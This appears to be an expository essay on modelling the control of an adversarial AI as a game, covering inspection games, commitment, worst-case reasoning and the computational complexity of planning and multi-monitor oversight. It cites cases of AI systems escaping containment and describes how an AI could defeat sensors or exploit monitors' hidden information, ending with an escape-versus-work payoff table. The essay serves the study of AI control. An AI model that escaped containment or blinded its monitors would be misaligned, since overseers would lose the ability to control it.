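# Why controlling a powerful adversarial AI is hard to analyse as a game

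## Control as a game, and an example that can be solved

In AI safety, containment means limiting what an AI system can affect outside the environment it runs in. The controller is the people and systems that set the rules, run the checks and cap what the AI may do. One way to study how well these limits hold is to use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and treat the controller and the AI as players in a game. Analysts usually assume that the AI is adversarial, meaning that it picks whatever actions are worst for the controller. They make this assumption to study the worst case, not to predict how real systems will behave.

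Mathematicians have solved some games of this kind exactly. For others, the calculation is too long, no general method exists, or nobody can write the game down correctly. Controlling a powerful AI has features that make all three problems more likely. These features are easiest to see by comparison with a game that has an exact solution. One such game comes from arms control in the early 1960s, and it resembles the situation of a controller who can check only some of what an AI does.

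### The containment problem

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) describe the problem such a controller faces. Researchers need a container in which they can safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with something like the breadth of human ability. They also need to be able to trust the results, while knowing neither the AI's motives nor its abilities. They learn about these mainly by testing the AI, so they have to build the container before they know how strong it needs to be. Babcock and colleagues point out that the tests that would show whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves".

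Their illustration is an AI trained to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in Mario games that let them skip levels and even run their own code, which they can use to set the score to the largest number its four-byte field can hold. An AI that explored thoroughly would find such bugs too, and would have no reason to think of them as bugs. If the software around the game then copied the score into a wider number format before showing it to the AI, the AI could get a still higher score by breaking out of the game and onto the host computer. It would do this to get more points, not out of ill will toward anyone.

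A container good enough for this has to meet six requirements. It must block every input and output channel the developers did not intend, including unusual ones such as radio interference and deleted files left on a disk. It must keep logs and debugging information out of the AI's control. It needs tripwires (automatic checks that halt the run when something looks wrong) that the AI cannot remove or inspect in detail. Runs must be repeatable, so researchers can replay suspicious behaviour. The hardware must return to a clean state afterwards, and parallel tests must not leak information to each other. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements.

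Containment also has drawbacks. An AGI that could only answer a few multiple-choice questions could hardly talk its way out, but it would be much less useful and much harder to study. Babcock and colleagues therefore sorted containment into light, medium and heavy according to the burden on developers, and thought the research of 2016 needed only the light kind. They expected significant time to pass before anyone built an AI for which containment was relevant, but such AIs now exist. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was tightening the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets,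 as one reason OpenAI is temporarily slowing the scaling of its models.

Containment becomes a game once both sides have choices to make. *The Oversight Game* (2025) gives a simple example in which, at each step, an AI agent either acts or asks, and a human overseer either trusts or oversees. Many other researchers design and test specific schemes for supervising models they do not trust.

### A game with an exact answer

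Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods coming off an assembly line or seismic tremors that might be nuclear tests. Dresher allowed for the possibility that the other side tampers with what is sampled to make detection less likely, whereas ordinary sampling theory takes it as given. The idea was later applied to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, uses that Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) surveyed in *Inspection games*.

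The controller plays the inspector, and the opponent plays the inspected party. The game lasts n periods, and the controller can inspect in m of them. The opponent may break the rules once, in a period of its choosing, or not at all. If it breaks them in a period without an inspection, the controller loses 1. If it breaks them during an inspection, the controller is certain to catch it and gains 1, and the game ends. If the opponent never breaks the rules, the result is 0.

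Most of the vocabulary of game theory applies to this example. The players are the controller and the opponent, and the payoffs are −1, 1 and 0. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Information means what each player can observe during play. The opponent has more of it, because it sees every inspection as it happens and can count how many remain, whereas the controller learns of a violation only by inspecting at the right time. A strategy is a rule for what a player does in every situation the player can distinguish. In a two-period game, "inspect in period one if a die shows 1 or 2, otherwise in period two" is a strategy because it covers every case, while "inspect in period one" is a single move.

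Take that two-period game, with one inspection. The table gives the controller's payoff for each combination of first-period choices.

| | Opponent complies in period 1 | Opponent violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller inspects in period 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Controller waits | 0 | −1 |

The right-hand column follows directly from the rules, but the left-hand column requires looking ahead to the second period. If the controller uses its inspection while the opponent is complying, the opponent sees this, knows there will be no inspection in the second period, and violates then, so the controller loses 1. If the controller waits, the opponent knows it can still inspect in the second period and complies then too.

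The controller loses 1 if it makes any fixed choice. If it always inspects in the first period, the opponent violates in the second, and if it always waits, the opponent violates in the first. The controller does better with a mixed strategy, which chooses at random with set probabilities. The smallest game that needs a mixed strategy is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player always loses, so each does best to toss the coin.

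In the inspection game, the controller must choose how to weight its coin. Suppose it inspects in period one with probability p. Against an opponent that complies in period one, its average payoff is p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0, or −p. Against an opponent that violates in period one, its average payoff is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1. As p rises, the first payoff falls and the second rises, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal. Setting −p = 2p − 1 gives p = 1/3, and both payoffs are then −1/3.

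The opponent can do the same calculation. If it violates first with probability q, the controller averages 2q − 1 by inspecting and −q by waiting. These are equal at q = 1/3, and the result is again −1/3. So the controller can guarantee that it loses no more than a third of a unit on average, and the opponent can guarantee that the controller loses no less. That shared number is the value of the game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the two guarantees match in this way in two-player zero-sum games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) stresses how much of this tidiness disappears when the players' goals are not exactly opposed.

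Longer games yield to the same method, because the entries in the left-hand column are themselves the values of shorter games. With three periods and one inspection, a controller that inspects while the opponent complies has nothing left and gets −1. A controller that waits while the opponent complies finds itself in the two-period game just solved, worth −1/3. Put those two numbers in the left-hand column, balance the columns as before, and p comes out at 1/4 and the value at −1/2. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved a wider family of these games, with several violations of different worth, and Dresher's game is a special case of the result:

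value = − C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For n = 3 and m = 1 the formula gives −2/4, as above. For n = 10 and m = 5 it gives −126/638, so a controller who inspects half the time still loses about 0.20 units on average.

A differently scaled version of the game confirms the arithmetic. Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* describes a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector gets 1 for catching the smuggler, 0 if the smuggler crosses undetected and, in one of the cases Dresher solved, 1/2 if the smuggler never tries. Doubling those payoffs and subtracting 1 gives the payoffs used here. The paper's formula gives 1/3 for two periods and one inspection, which converts to −1/3.

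In the solution to the three-period game, the controller inspects in period one with probability 1/4, in period two with probability 1/4 and in period three with probability 1/2. An opponent that violates immediately is caught a quarter of the time, which gives the controller an average payoff of −1/2. The average is the same against an opponent that waits one period and then violates, and against one that waits for the inspection to pass and complies if it hasn't come before the last period. An even schedule, with probability 1/3 for each period, is probably what most people would have chosen, but it lowers the controller's guarantee to −2/3, because an opponent that waits for the inspection to pass can then violate freely two times in three.

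The controller could carry out its schedule in two ways. It could draw the inspection period before the game begins, or it could decide as it goes, inspecting in period one with probability 1/4, in period two with probability 1/3 if it hasn't yet used the inspection, and in period three for certain if it still hasn't. The two procedures are equivalent because the controller has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it has seen or done. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this equivalence holds for any player with perfect recall. A controller that could not remember whether it had already inspected could not follow the second procedure.

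The result depends on the opponent's memory. If the opponent's memory is wiped between periods in the two-period game, it cannot tell whether the inspection has happened. The controller can then inspect in either period with equal probability, and a violation in either period has an even chance of detection. The value rises from −1/3 to 0, because the opponent's advantage came entirely from observing whether the inspection had happened.

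### Announcing the strategy in advance

A player commits when it publicly chooses its strategy first and cannot change it afterwards. An inspector can do this. Discussing the arms-control model that Michael Maschler studied in 1966, Ferguson and Melolidakis note that it is reasonable to let the inspector announce a mixed strategy, while the other side can hardly announce a plan to break the treaty. The inspector announces only the probabilities and keeps the draw secret.

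In a zero-sum game the controller gains nothing from commitment. Its 1/3 probability of inspecting first is already safe against an opponent that knows it. But the zero-sum payoffs are a little artificial, since an inspector would normally prefer no violation to a caught one. Suppose a caught violation instead gives the controller a payoff of −1/2 and the opponent −1, with the rest of the two-period game unchanged. Without commitment, the controller still inspects first with probability 1/3, the opponent violates at once with probability 2/3, and the controller's average payoff is −2/3. Now suppose the controller commits to the same 1/3 by using a randomising device whose odds the opponent can verify, which von Stengel calls a roulette wheel. The opponent then does no better by violating while an inspection remains than by waiting, and the controller can break this tie by inspecting very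 slightly more often. The opponent therefore complies until the inspection has been used. The controller's average loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3, although it inspects no more than before.

Commitment also determines whether heavier penalties help the controller. If the opponent's penalty for being caught rises from 1 to 4 and the controller cannot commit, the opponent still violates with probability 2/3. The controller inspects in the first period with probability 1/6 instead of 1/3, and its average loss stays the same. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to the auditing of AI systems, calls this pattern the "paradox of penalties". It also cites laboratory experiments in which human offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts, so the paradox may be weaker in practice. With commitment, the heavier penalty reduces the controller's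 loss from 1/3 to 1/6.

### Why analysts assume hostility

In the original game, the controller's strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least −1/3, whatever the opponent does. The same strategy yields 0 if the opponent is honest, and 0 on average if the opponent picks its period by tossing a coin and ignores inspections. A controller that planned for one of these milder opponents, for example by never inspecting until the second period, would have no such guarantee and could lose the full unit to an attentive opponent.

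Besides this mathematical reason for assuming the worst, there are practical ones. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, collects them and usefully keeps them separate, since they justify different amounts of pessimism. One reason applies when an AI is searching for a way past the checks. Even if only a tiny share of its possible actions would do harm, the search picks out exactly those actions, and a team of ten clever reviewers will probably miss one. Blocking some ways past the checks while leaving others open therefore achieves little.

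Another reason comes from cryptography and doesn't depend on any belief about the AI. Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message. Usually nobody is listening, but a method that works against this eavesdropper also works in every easier case, and not the other way round. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay added that the worst case is often far simpler to reason about than a realistic one. The inspection game is an example, since the controller did not need to estimate how likely the opponent was to be honest.

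This pessimism has limits, and Shlegeris thinks researchers often apply it too widely. The process that trains an AI is not an adversary. If half the models it might produce are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about a half, so the risk depends on how common the bad models are. When an AI is actively looking for a gap, the risk depends instead on whether any gap exists. Worst-case assumptions also stop being useful when they make a problem impossible by definition. An analyst learns nothing by proving that no container can hold an opponent that can do anything.

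### What the solution relies on

The inspection game is solvable because of a number of assumptions, all of which are easy to overlook in so small a table.

- There are only two players. A third party with its own aims would add a dimension to the table and could side with either.
- The players' goals are exactly opposed, which is why a single number can serve as the guarantee for both.
- The analyst knows every action open to each side. The opponent can comply or violate, and there is no third thing it might do.
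- An inspection never misses a violation in progress.
- The opponent is a known quantity: the controller knows what it wants, what it can see and what it remembers.
- The most the controller can lose is 1. An average is a sensible guide for someone who can afford to lose on one occasion.
- The analyst is able to work out the answer, and the opponent cannot see any further into the game than the analyst can.

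Some of these assumptions can be relaxed without making the game much harder to solve. If an inspection catches a violation only half the time, the value of the two-period game drops from −1/3 to −1/2. The calculation is no harder than before if the controller knows the detection rate, but it becomes harder if the controller doesn't.

The controller's ignorance of past violations is also harmless, though with several violations this depends on the penalties. If only one violation is possible and the opponent has already got away with it, nothing the controller does matters any more, so the controller can safely act as though the violation were still to come. Von Stengel proved that the same inspection probabilities work for several violations, but only if the penalty for each stays proportional to what that violation would have earned. Under any other penalties, the best probability depends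 on how many violations have already succeeded, which the controller cannot see. Maschler asked in 1991 whether the solution for a fully informed inspector could still be useful in that case, and von Stengel left the question open.

Small changes to the rules can greatly change the answer. In von Stengel's game, which ends when a violation is caught, a controller with one inspection over twenty periods should inspect in the first period with probability 1/21 if the opponent is free to violate every time. Ferguson and Melolidakis solve a version with equivalent payoffs in which a caught smuggler pays a penalty and continues, and the first-period probability is then 1/2. An analyst who misread that one rule would get this probability wrong by a factor of about ten.

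The calculation is also short, because all that matters at any point is how many periods and inspections are left. Ten periods with five inspections allow 252 different inspection schedules, but the step-by-step method needs only 25 two-by-two tables. For forty periods and twenty inspections, it needs 400 tables, compared with about 138 billion schedules. This saving can disappear in games where what happened in earlier periods also matters.

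### Three meanings of "intractable"

People who say that controlling an advanced AI is intractable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A game can be solvable in principle but need more time or memory than anyone has. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how fast these requirements grow as the problem gets larger. Faster machines and better methods help, sometimes a great deal, as the 400 tables show.

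A class of questions is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer every question in the class correctly, however long it runs. The standard example is whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Undecidability is a property of the class as a whole, so a person or a machine can still prove that a particular program stops, and for many programs this is obvious.

Finally, a game can be impossible to model correctly. If nobody can write down the true players, actions, information and payoffs, the analyst ends up solving a different game. More computing power would not fix this. The two-by-two table above takes a minute to solve whether or not it describes a real situation, and nobody can tell from the solution whether it does.

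All three concern the analyst, and how easily a game can be analysed doesn't determine how well the controller does in it. If the controller has one inspection in a hundred periods, a one-line formula gives the value of the game as −99/101, so the controller loses almost the full unit against an opponent who plays well. No one can fill in a table for the Mario-playing AI, because its possible moves include bugs that nobody has found yet. But Babcock and colleagues allow that what it does after breaking out "may be harmless", so a controller who never managed to write the game down could still lose nothing.

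## Hidden information and the cost of computing a strategy

The inspection game took little computation to solve because both players knew the only two numbers that mattered, the periods left and the inspections left. A containment problem can rarely be summarised this way. A controller may see an AI's outputs without seeing how the AI produced them, and two monitoring systems may watch different parts of the same machine. Computer scientists have shown that each kind of missing information steeply increases the computation needed to find a good strategy.

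### How theorists measure cost

Complexity classes group problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. For a game, the input is its full description, usually tables listing every state, action, probability and payoff. To make tasks comparable, theorists turn each into a yes-or-no question. For the task of finding the best strategy, they ask whether some strategy is worth at least a certain amount. Finding the best strategy is at least as hard as answering that question.

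In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues use five classes of problems, each containing the one before it.

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. If the work grows as the cube, doubling the input multiplies it by eight.
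- NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take much longer, as with a large sudoku.
- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the questions that a computer can answer in exponential time, where one extra item in the input may double the work.
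- NEXP relates to EXP as NP relates to P. A "yes" has a proof, but the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

A question is hard for a class if every question in the class translates efficiently into it, so that a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for the whole class. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, and therefore smaller than NEXP. They believe that all five classes differ, but have not proved this for any two adjacent classes in the list.

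### One decision-maker

The simplest case has chance but no opponent. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the decision-maker sees the current state, acts and collects a reward. Chance then picks the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Earlier history therefore doesn't matter, and the decision-maker can plan backwards from the last time step, as in the inspection game. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a running time of around K⁴ computational steps when there are at most K states, K actions and K time steps. The problem is P-complete, so it counts as easy.

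"Easy" is relative to the length of the tables, though. A machine with 300 on/off switches has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to list. An analyst who described containment at the level of a computer's memory would have this problem even if no information were hidden.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision-maker sees only a clue to the state, such as an alarm that sometimes fails to ring. One clue is not enough to identify the state, so earlier clues matter too. For a problem with two actions and two possible observations per step, Garrido-Merchán counts 1,024 possible histories of actions and observations after five steps and 1,048,576 after ten. A strategy must choose an action for every history that can arise, so the number of deterministic strategies has 103 digits for five steps and more than 105,000 digits for ten.

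The decision-maker can compress a history of observations into a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, without losing anything useful. Suppose a controller thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has tampered with a test machine. An alarm sounds in 80% of checks on a tampered machine and in 10% of checks on a clean one. One alarm raises the probability of tampering to about 30%, and a second raises it to about 77%. The controller can now forget the individual readings and keep only the 77%. But with a thousand possible states, a belief is a list of a thousand probabilities, and the number of points in a grid fine enough to cover all such lists grows exponentially with the number of states.

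Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. Polynomial memory is enough because a program can work through the histories one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch and a running total, but this can take exponential time. Settling for a nearly optimal strategy doesn't help in general. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi explain in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) that approximating the best value to within a fixed error is also PSPACE-hard. A controller could save effort by reacting only to the latest observation, but finding the best such strategy is NP-hard, and it may do arbitrarily worse than a strategy with memory.

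If the process has no last step, the problem becomes undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can tell, for every such process, whether some strategy achieves at least a given value. Discounting future rewards makes approximate answers computable. If each step counts for 90% of the one before and no step's reward exceeds 1, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.0003 to the total, so the analyst can stop there. Without a discount, even the approximate problem is undecidable, and a controller that cares as much about an escape in ten years as about one tomorrow has no discount.

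### What informative sensors change

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also gave a simpler proof that planning is at least NP-hard. Golowich and colleagues noticed that in the problems used in this proof, the planner receives no information about the hidden state. Real monitoring is rarely that bad, so they asked what happens when every observation is at least somewhat informative.

The condition requires that, for any two beliefs about the state, the observations they predict differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do, for some fixed γ above zero. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise meets the condition with γ = 1/2. Under this condition, an error in the starting belief fades exponentially fast on average as observations arrive, so the planner can use only a window of recent events.

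Near-optimal planning then takes quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than polynomial time but slower than exponential time. A typical example is n to the power log₂ n. For n = 100, this is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which a large computer can perform, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Dobson and colleagues reached quasipolynomial time from a weaker condition, requiring only that some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is one half, the chance that at least one of the last ten guesses was right is above 99.9%. Everything before a correct guess is irrelevant. The planner doesn't know which guess was correct, but it can keep a probability for each.

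Both theorems allow the system to move in any way and restrict only the sensors, which are often the part a controller can improve. Both also assume that the planner knows exactly how the sensors behave and that chance drives the system. An adversarial AI that could blind a sensor would remove the condition that the reduction in computation depends on.

### Monitors who cannot compare notes

A controller is often several people or programs. Suppose two monitors have the same goal, see different parts of a system, and cannot talk to each other while it runs. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best pair of strategies for them is NEXP-hard, and NEXP-complete if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.

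Computing a strategy becomes much harder with two monitors because a belief about the state is no longer enough for either to choose its best action. The first monitor can still work out how likely tampering is, but its best action also depends on what the second is about to do, which in turn depends on what the second has seen. The first can only guess at that, and the second has the same problem with the first. Because they have no common belief from which to plan each step together, the designer must choose a complete rulebook for each monitor in advance and can judge the two only as a pair. Each rulebook has an entry for every history its monitor might see. Writing out a pair takes exponential time, and so does checking how well it performs, which is why the problem is in NEXP.

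Bernstein and colleagues showed that no method is much faster by translating a tiling puzzle into a game of this kind. The puzzle consists of some types of tile, rules about which types may lie next to each other, and a square board to fill. Twenty binary digits are enough to specify a board about a million squares on each side. In the game, a referee picks two squares at random, shows one to each player and asks each which tile belongs there. The players lose if they name different tiles for the same square, or if they name tiles for adjacent squares that may not lie next to each other. A player who saw both squares could make up consistent answers, but because each player sees only one, they can be sure of winning only if they agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board. Deciding whether they can be sure of winning therefore means deciding whether such a tiling exists.

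The result holds even if the two monitors' observations, put together, would reveal the state completely. In that case, the difficulty comes entirely from dividing the observations between them. If they could pool what they see at every step, they would face an ordinary MDP, which is easy to solve. Pooling only occasionally helps much less. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm in which the number of cases grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps between exchanges. If monitors have no memory and react only to their latest observation, the problem is NP-complete, whether there is one monitor or several.

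### Two teams against each other

That last result comes from *Competition adds complexity*, a 2007 paper by Goldsmith and Mundhenk that is mainly about two opposing teams. The problem is to decide whether the first team has strategies that give every member a positive average reward whatever the second team does. They proved this problem complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, the class of questions that the guess-and-check method of NEXP can settle if it may also consult a device that answers any NP question. Checking a pair of rulebooks for a team without opponents means computing an average, but with opponents the checker must also confirm that no reply defeats the rulebooks. There are too many replies to try one by one, so the checker uses the oracle for this step.

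The theorem does not cover the case that matters most for containment, because its proof again depends on questioning team members separately and so needs at least two on each team. Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open how hard the problem is for one player against one, or one against many. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, set out to settle this but instead proved the same complexity for a different question, with teams of any size. In Allen's version, the first team has to do well only against opponents who also do well for themselves. This is a reasonable model of commercial rivals but a poor fit for worst-case analysis, since an adversarial AI may accept any loss to itself to harm the controller.

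Goldsmith and Mundhenk's players also follow deterministic strategies. This excludes randomised rules such as "inspect first with probability 1/3", which the controller in the inspection game depended on.

### Where structure keeps the cost down

Random choice makes a large difference when there are only two players, their goals are exactly opposed and both have perfect recall. Garrido-Merchán credits Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo with proving in 1992 that an analyst can solve such a game in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play. Von Stengel later found a compact way to do the calculation. A player with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has about a million full strategies, and the direct method needs a probability for each. Von Stengel's method needs a weight only for each sequence of the player's own moves. In the three-period inspection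 game, "inspect at once" has weight 1/4 and "wait" has 3/4, which then divides into 1/4 for "wait, then inspect" and 1/2 for "wait twice". The weights after each decision must add up to the weight before it. An analyst can then find the best weights with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best value under constraints of this kind.

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes another case that takes little computation. If both players see the true state, the analyst can work backwards from the end of the game and solve one small table per state.

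The tree method is limited by how large the game tree can get. With ten possible events at each of thirty steps, the tree has 10³⁰ branches, so a method that is fast for the size of the tree may still be far too slow to use, even when the rules of the game are short.

Perfect recall is also essential, because without it, computing the payoff a player can guarantee is NP-hard. A player who forgets its earlier moves may reach the same decision through several different sequences of moves, so the weights on its next moves no longer sum to the weight of a single earlier sequence. Two monitors that share a goal but not their logs are in the same position as one player with imperfect recall.

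Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that the best strategy to commit to is also easy to compute in some games and hard in others. Suppose a game has two players, its payoffs fit in a table, and the controller announces its mixed strategy first. For each action open to the opponent, the controller solves one linear program to find the best announcement that would make the opponent willing to choose that action. It then uses the best of these announcements. But the problem becomes NP-hard if the opponent could be one of several types with different goals and the controller doesn't know which. Each type may reply differently, so ten types with four actions each have about a million combinations of replies.

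### Which side sees more

*Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game* (2019) notes that analysts can turn a single decision-maker's problem with hidden information into a fully observable problem over beliefs, but generally cannot do the same for a game with hidden information on both sides. In a zero-sum game, they can do so if both players receive the same observations. According to *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), planning methods for a single decision-maker also carry over if one player sees everything, including the other's moves and observations. That player can work out what the other believes, so the analyst again has a shared belief to work from.

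Chatterjee and Doyen (2014), in *Games with a Weak Adversary*, study the harder case, in which the adversary sees only part of the state. In their basic three-player game, players 1 and 3 are on the same side against player 2, the adversary. The question is whether player 1 has a strategy such that, for every strategy of player 2, player 3 has a strategy that achieves the objective. Player 3 chooses last, in reply to the other two strategies, so letting it see the whole state makes no difference. All strategies are deterministic and nothing happens by chance. Player 1 is less informed than player 2 if any two states that look the same to player 2 also look the same to player 1.

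If player 1 is less informed, the question is complete for 2-EXPTIME (doubly exponential time). The function 2^(2ⁿ), for example, exceeds four billion at n = 5 and has 309 digits at n = 10. Chatterjee and Doyen solve these games by tracking the set of states that player 2 considers possible, which turns the three-player game into an exponentially larger two-player game.

That technique can fail if player 1 is better informed than player 2. Even if player 1 sees the entire state and only has to reach a target once, the memory its strategy needs may grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). An algorithm exists for this case, and for the objective of always staying within a set of safe states, which is closer to containment. For the safety objective, the analyst has to count the distinct paths to each state that player 2 considers possible,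 because a list of those states is not enough. No general algorithm exists if two players on the same side each see something that the other misses.

Giving player 1 better information makes the game harder to analyse, because it adds strategies that exploit what player 2 cannot see. It never makes the game harder for player 1 to win, since player 1 can ignore the information.

Player 3 has no obvious counterpart in containment, but Chatterjee and Doyen show that random moves can take player 3's place when the objective is to reach a target. The answer is "yes" exactly when player 1 has a strategy that reaches the target with probability above zero against every strategy of player 2. If player 1 is the controller and the target is catching a violation, the question is whether the controller can ensure some chance of catching one, which is a far weaker aim than a good average payoff.

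The difficulty of computing a strategy can depend on how much the AI is assumed to see. In one class of games, player 1 sees only part of the state, chance plays a role, and player 1 wants to reach its target with probability 1 using a deterministic strategy. Deciding whether it has such a strategy is complete for exponential time if the opponent sees everything, and complete for doubly exponential time if the opponent sees more than player 1 but not everything. If player 1 may randomise, both versions are complete for exponential time. In these cases, then, assuming that the AI sees everything never makes the problem harder, and makes it far easier when the strategy must be deterministic. Any guarantee found this way also holds against an AI that sees less, but the analyst may find no guarantee where a more realistic model would have given one.

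### What a hardness proof leaves open

These results all concern whole classes of games. If a class is NEXP-hard, no fast method solves every game in it, but particular games may still be easy to solve, as the inspection game was even though its violations were hidden.

Poker shows how large a game can be solved when its structure is favourable. In heads-up limit hold'em, two players bet fixed amounts on cards that are partly hidden from each other. Their goals are exactly opposed and they have perfect recall, so the tree method's guarantee applies. The game has about 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ points where a player must decide. Michael Bowling and three colleagues solved it for practical purposes in 2015, after running 4,800 processor cores for a little over two months. Even a perfect opponent would win on average less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory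 opening bets) per hand against their strategy. A human lifetime of play would be too short to tell the strategy from a flawless one. The game is still small compared with a computer, since just 58 on/off switches have nearly as many states.

Dobson and colleagues argue for optimism in general, because people solve many NP-hard problems in practice, where real problems have more structure than the worst ones. This argument is good for robots and medical treatment but weaker for containment, because an adversarial AI may have some influence over which situations arise and could steer the controller towards the hard ones. Every result here also assumes a complete and correct description of the game, which the poker researchers had because people wrote the rules.

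### Which results depend on conjectures

Some of these claims of difficulty are proven outright, while others depend on conjectures. In the table, "fast" means in time polynomial in the size of the game's description.

| Problem | Known cost | Has anyone ruled out a fast general method? |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker who sees everything | P-complete | No, one exists |
| One who sees part, limited steps | PSPACE-complete | Only if P ≠ PSPACE |
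| One who sees part, unlimited steps | Undecidable | Yes |
| Two cooperating players with separate views | NEXP-hard | Yes |
| Two competing teams of at least two | Complete for NEXP with an NP oracle | Yes |
| Chatterjee and Doyen's game, player 1 less informed | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Guaranteed payoff without perfect recall | NP-hard | Only if P ≠ NP |
| Commitment against an unknown type | NP-hard | Only if P ≠ NP |
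| Near-optimal planning with informative sensors | At most quasipolynomial | Not since October 2026 |

The result for cooperating players is unconditional because P is provably smaller than NEXP. The stronger claim that they need more than exponential time holds only if EXP and NEXP differ, which nobody has proved.

The last row of the table used to depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in which one must decide whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows roughly as n × log log n / √(log n), slightly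 more slowly than n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result.

Golowich and colleagues had used the hypothesis to prove that no algorithm could do much better than quasipolynomial time, even with informative sensors. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) relied on the same bound to argue that its learning method was close to optimal. Dobson and colleagues repeated the bound in November 2026, after the refutation. The hypothesis does imply the bound, but a false hypothesis is no evidence for it. The bound may still be true, as Fortnow says of the hypothesis's consequences in general, and none of these papers offers a polynomial-time planner that would disprove it.

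A weaker bound would probably still hold under a weaker assumption. By the original argument, a polynomial-time planner would give an algorithm for 3-SAT with an exponent of roughly √n, and the new algorithm is far slower than that.

The other rows are unchanged. The new algorithm does not affect the NP-hard problems because, as Fortnow explains, it does not speed up NP problems in general. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for instance, adds so many variables that the saving disappears. P versus NP also remains open. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems, but Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought it closer to an answer.

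## Several players and goals that only partly conflict

In the inspection game, the controller lost whatever the opponent gained. If the two sides share some goals, or a third player joins with its own aims, an analyst can solve the game completely and still not know what will happen.

### What pure opposition makes easy

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if the players can randomise. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are also the ones that guarantee each player the value of the game, so a controller that plays one will do at least that well on average against any opponent.

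Some zero-sum games have many equilibria, but this does little harm. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) explains that the equilibrium strategies may perform differently against an imperfect opponent, but all secure the same value against one that plays well. Even if the controller takes its strategy from one equilibrium and the opponent from another, the average result is still that value. Zero-sum games with more than one equilibrium are also unusual. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) argues briefly that a zero-sum game with no coincidences among its payoffs has exactly one equilibrium. Two equilibria would imply a continuous range of them, and a game without such coincidences has only finitely many.

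### When both sides could gain

Suppose a controller gives an AI either broad or restricted access to its computers, and the AI either does its work or tries to escape. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The AI wants computing resources for its own purposes, and it gets the most when it has broad access and does its work. In this invented example, each cell lists the controller's payoff first and the AI's second.

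| | AI works | AI tries to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Controller gives broad access | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Controller restricts access | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

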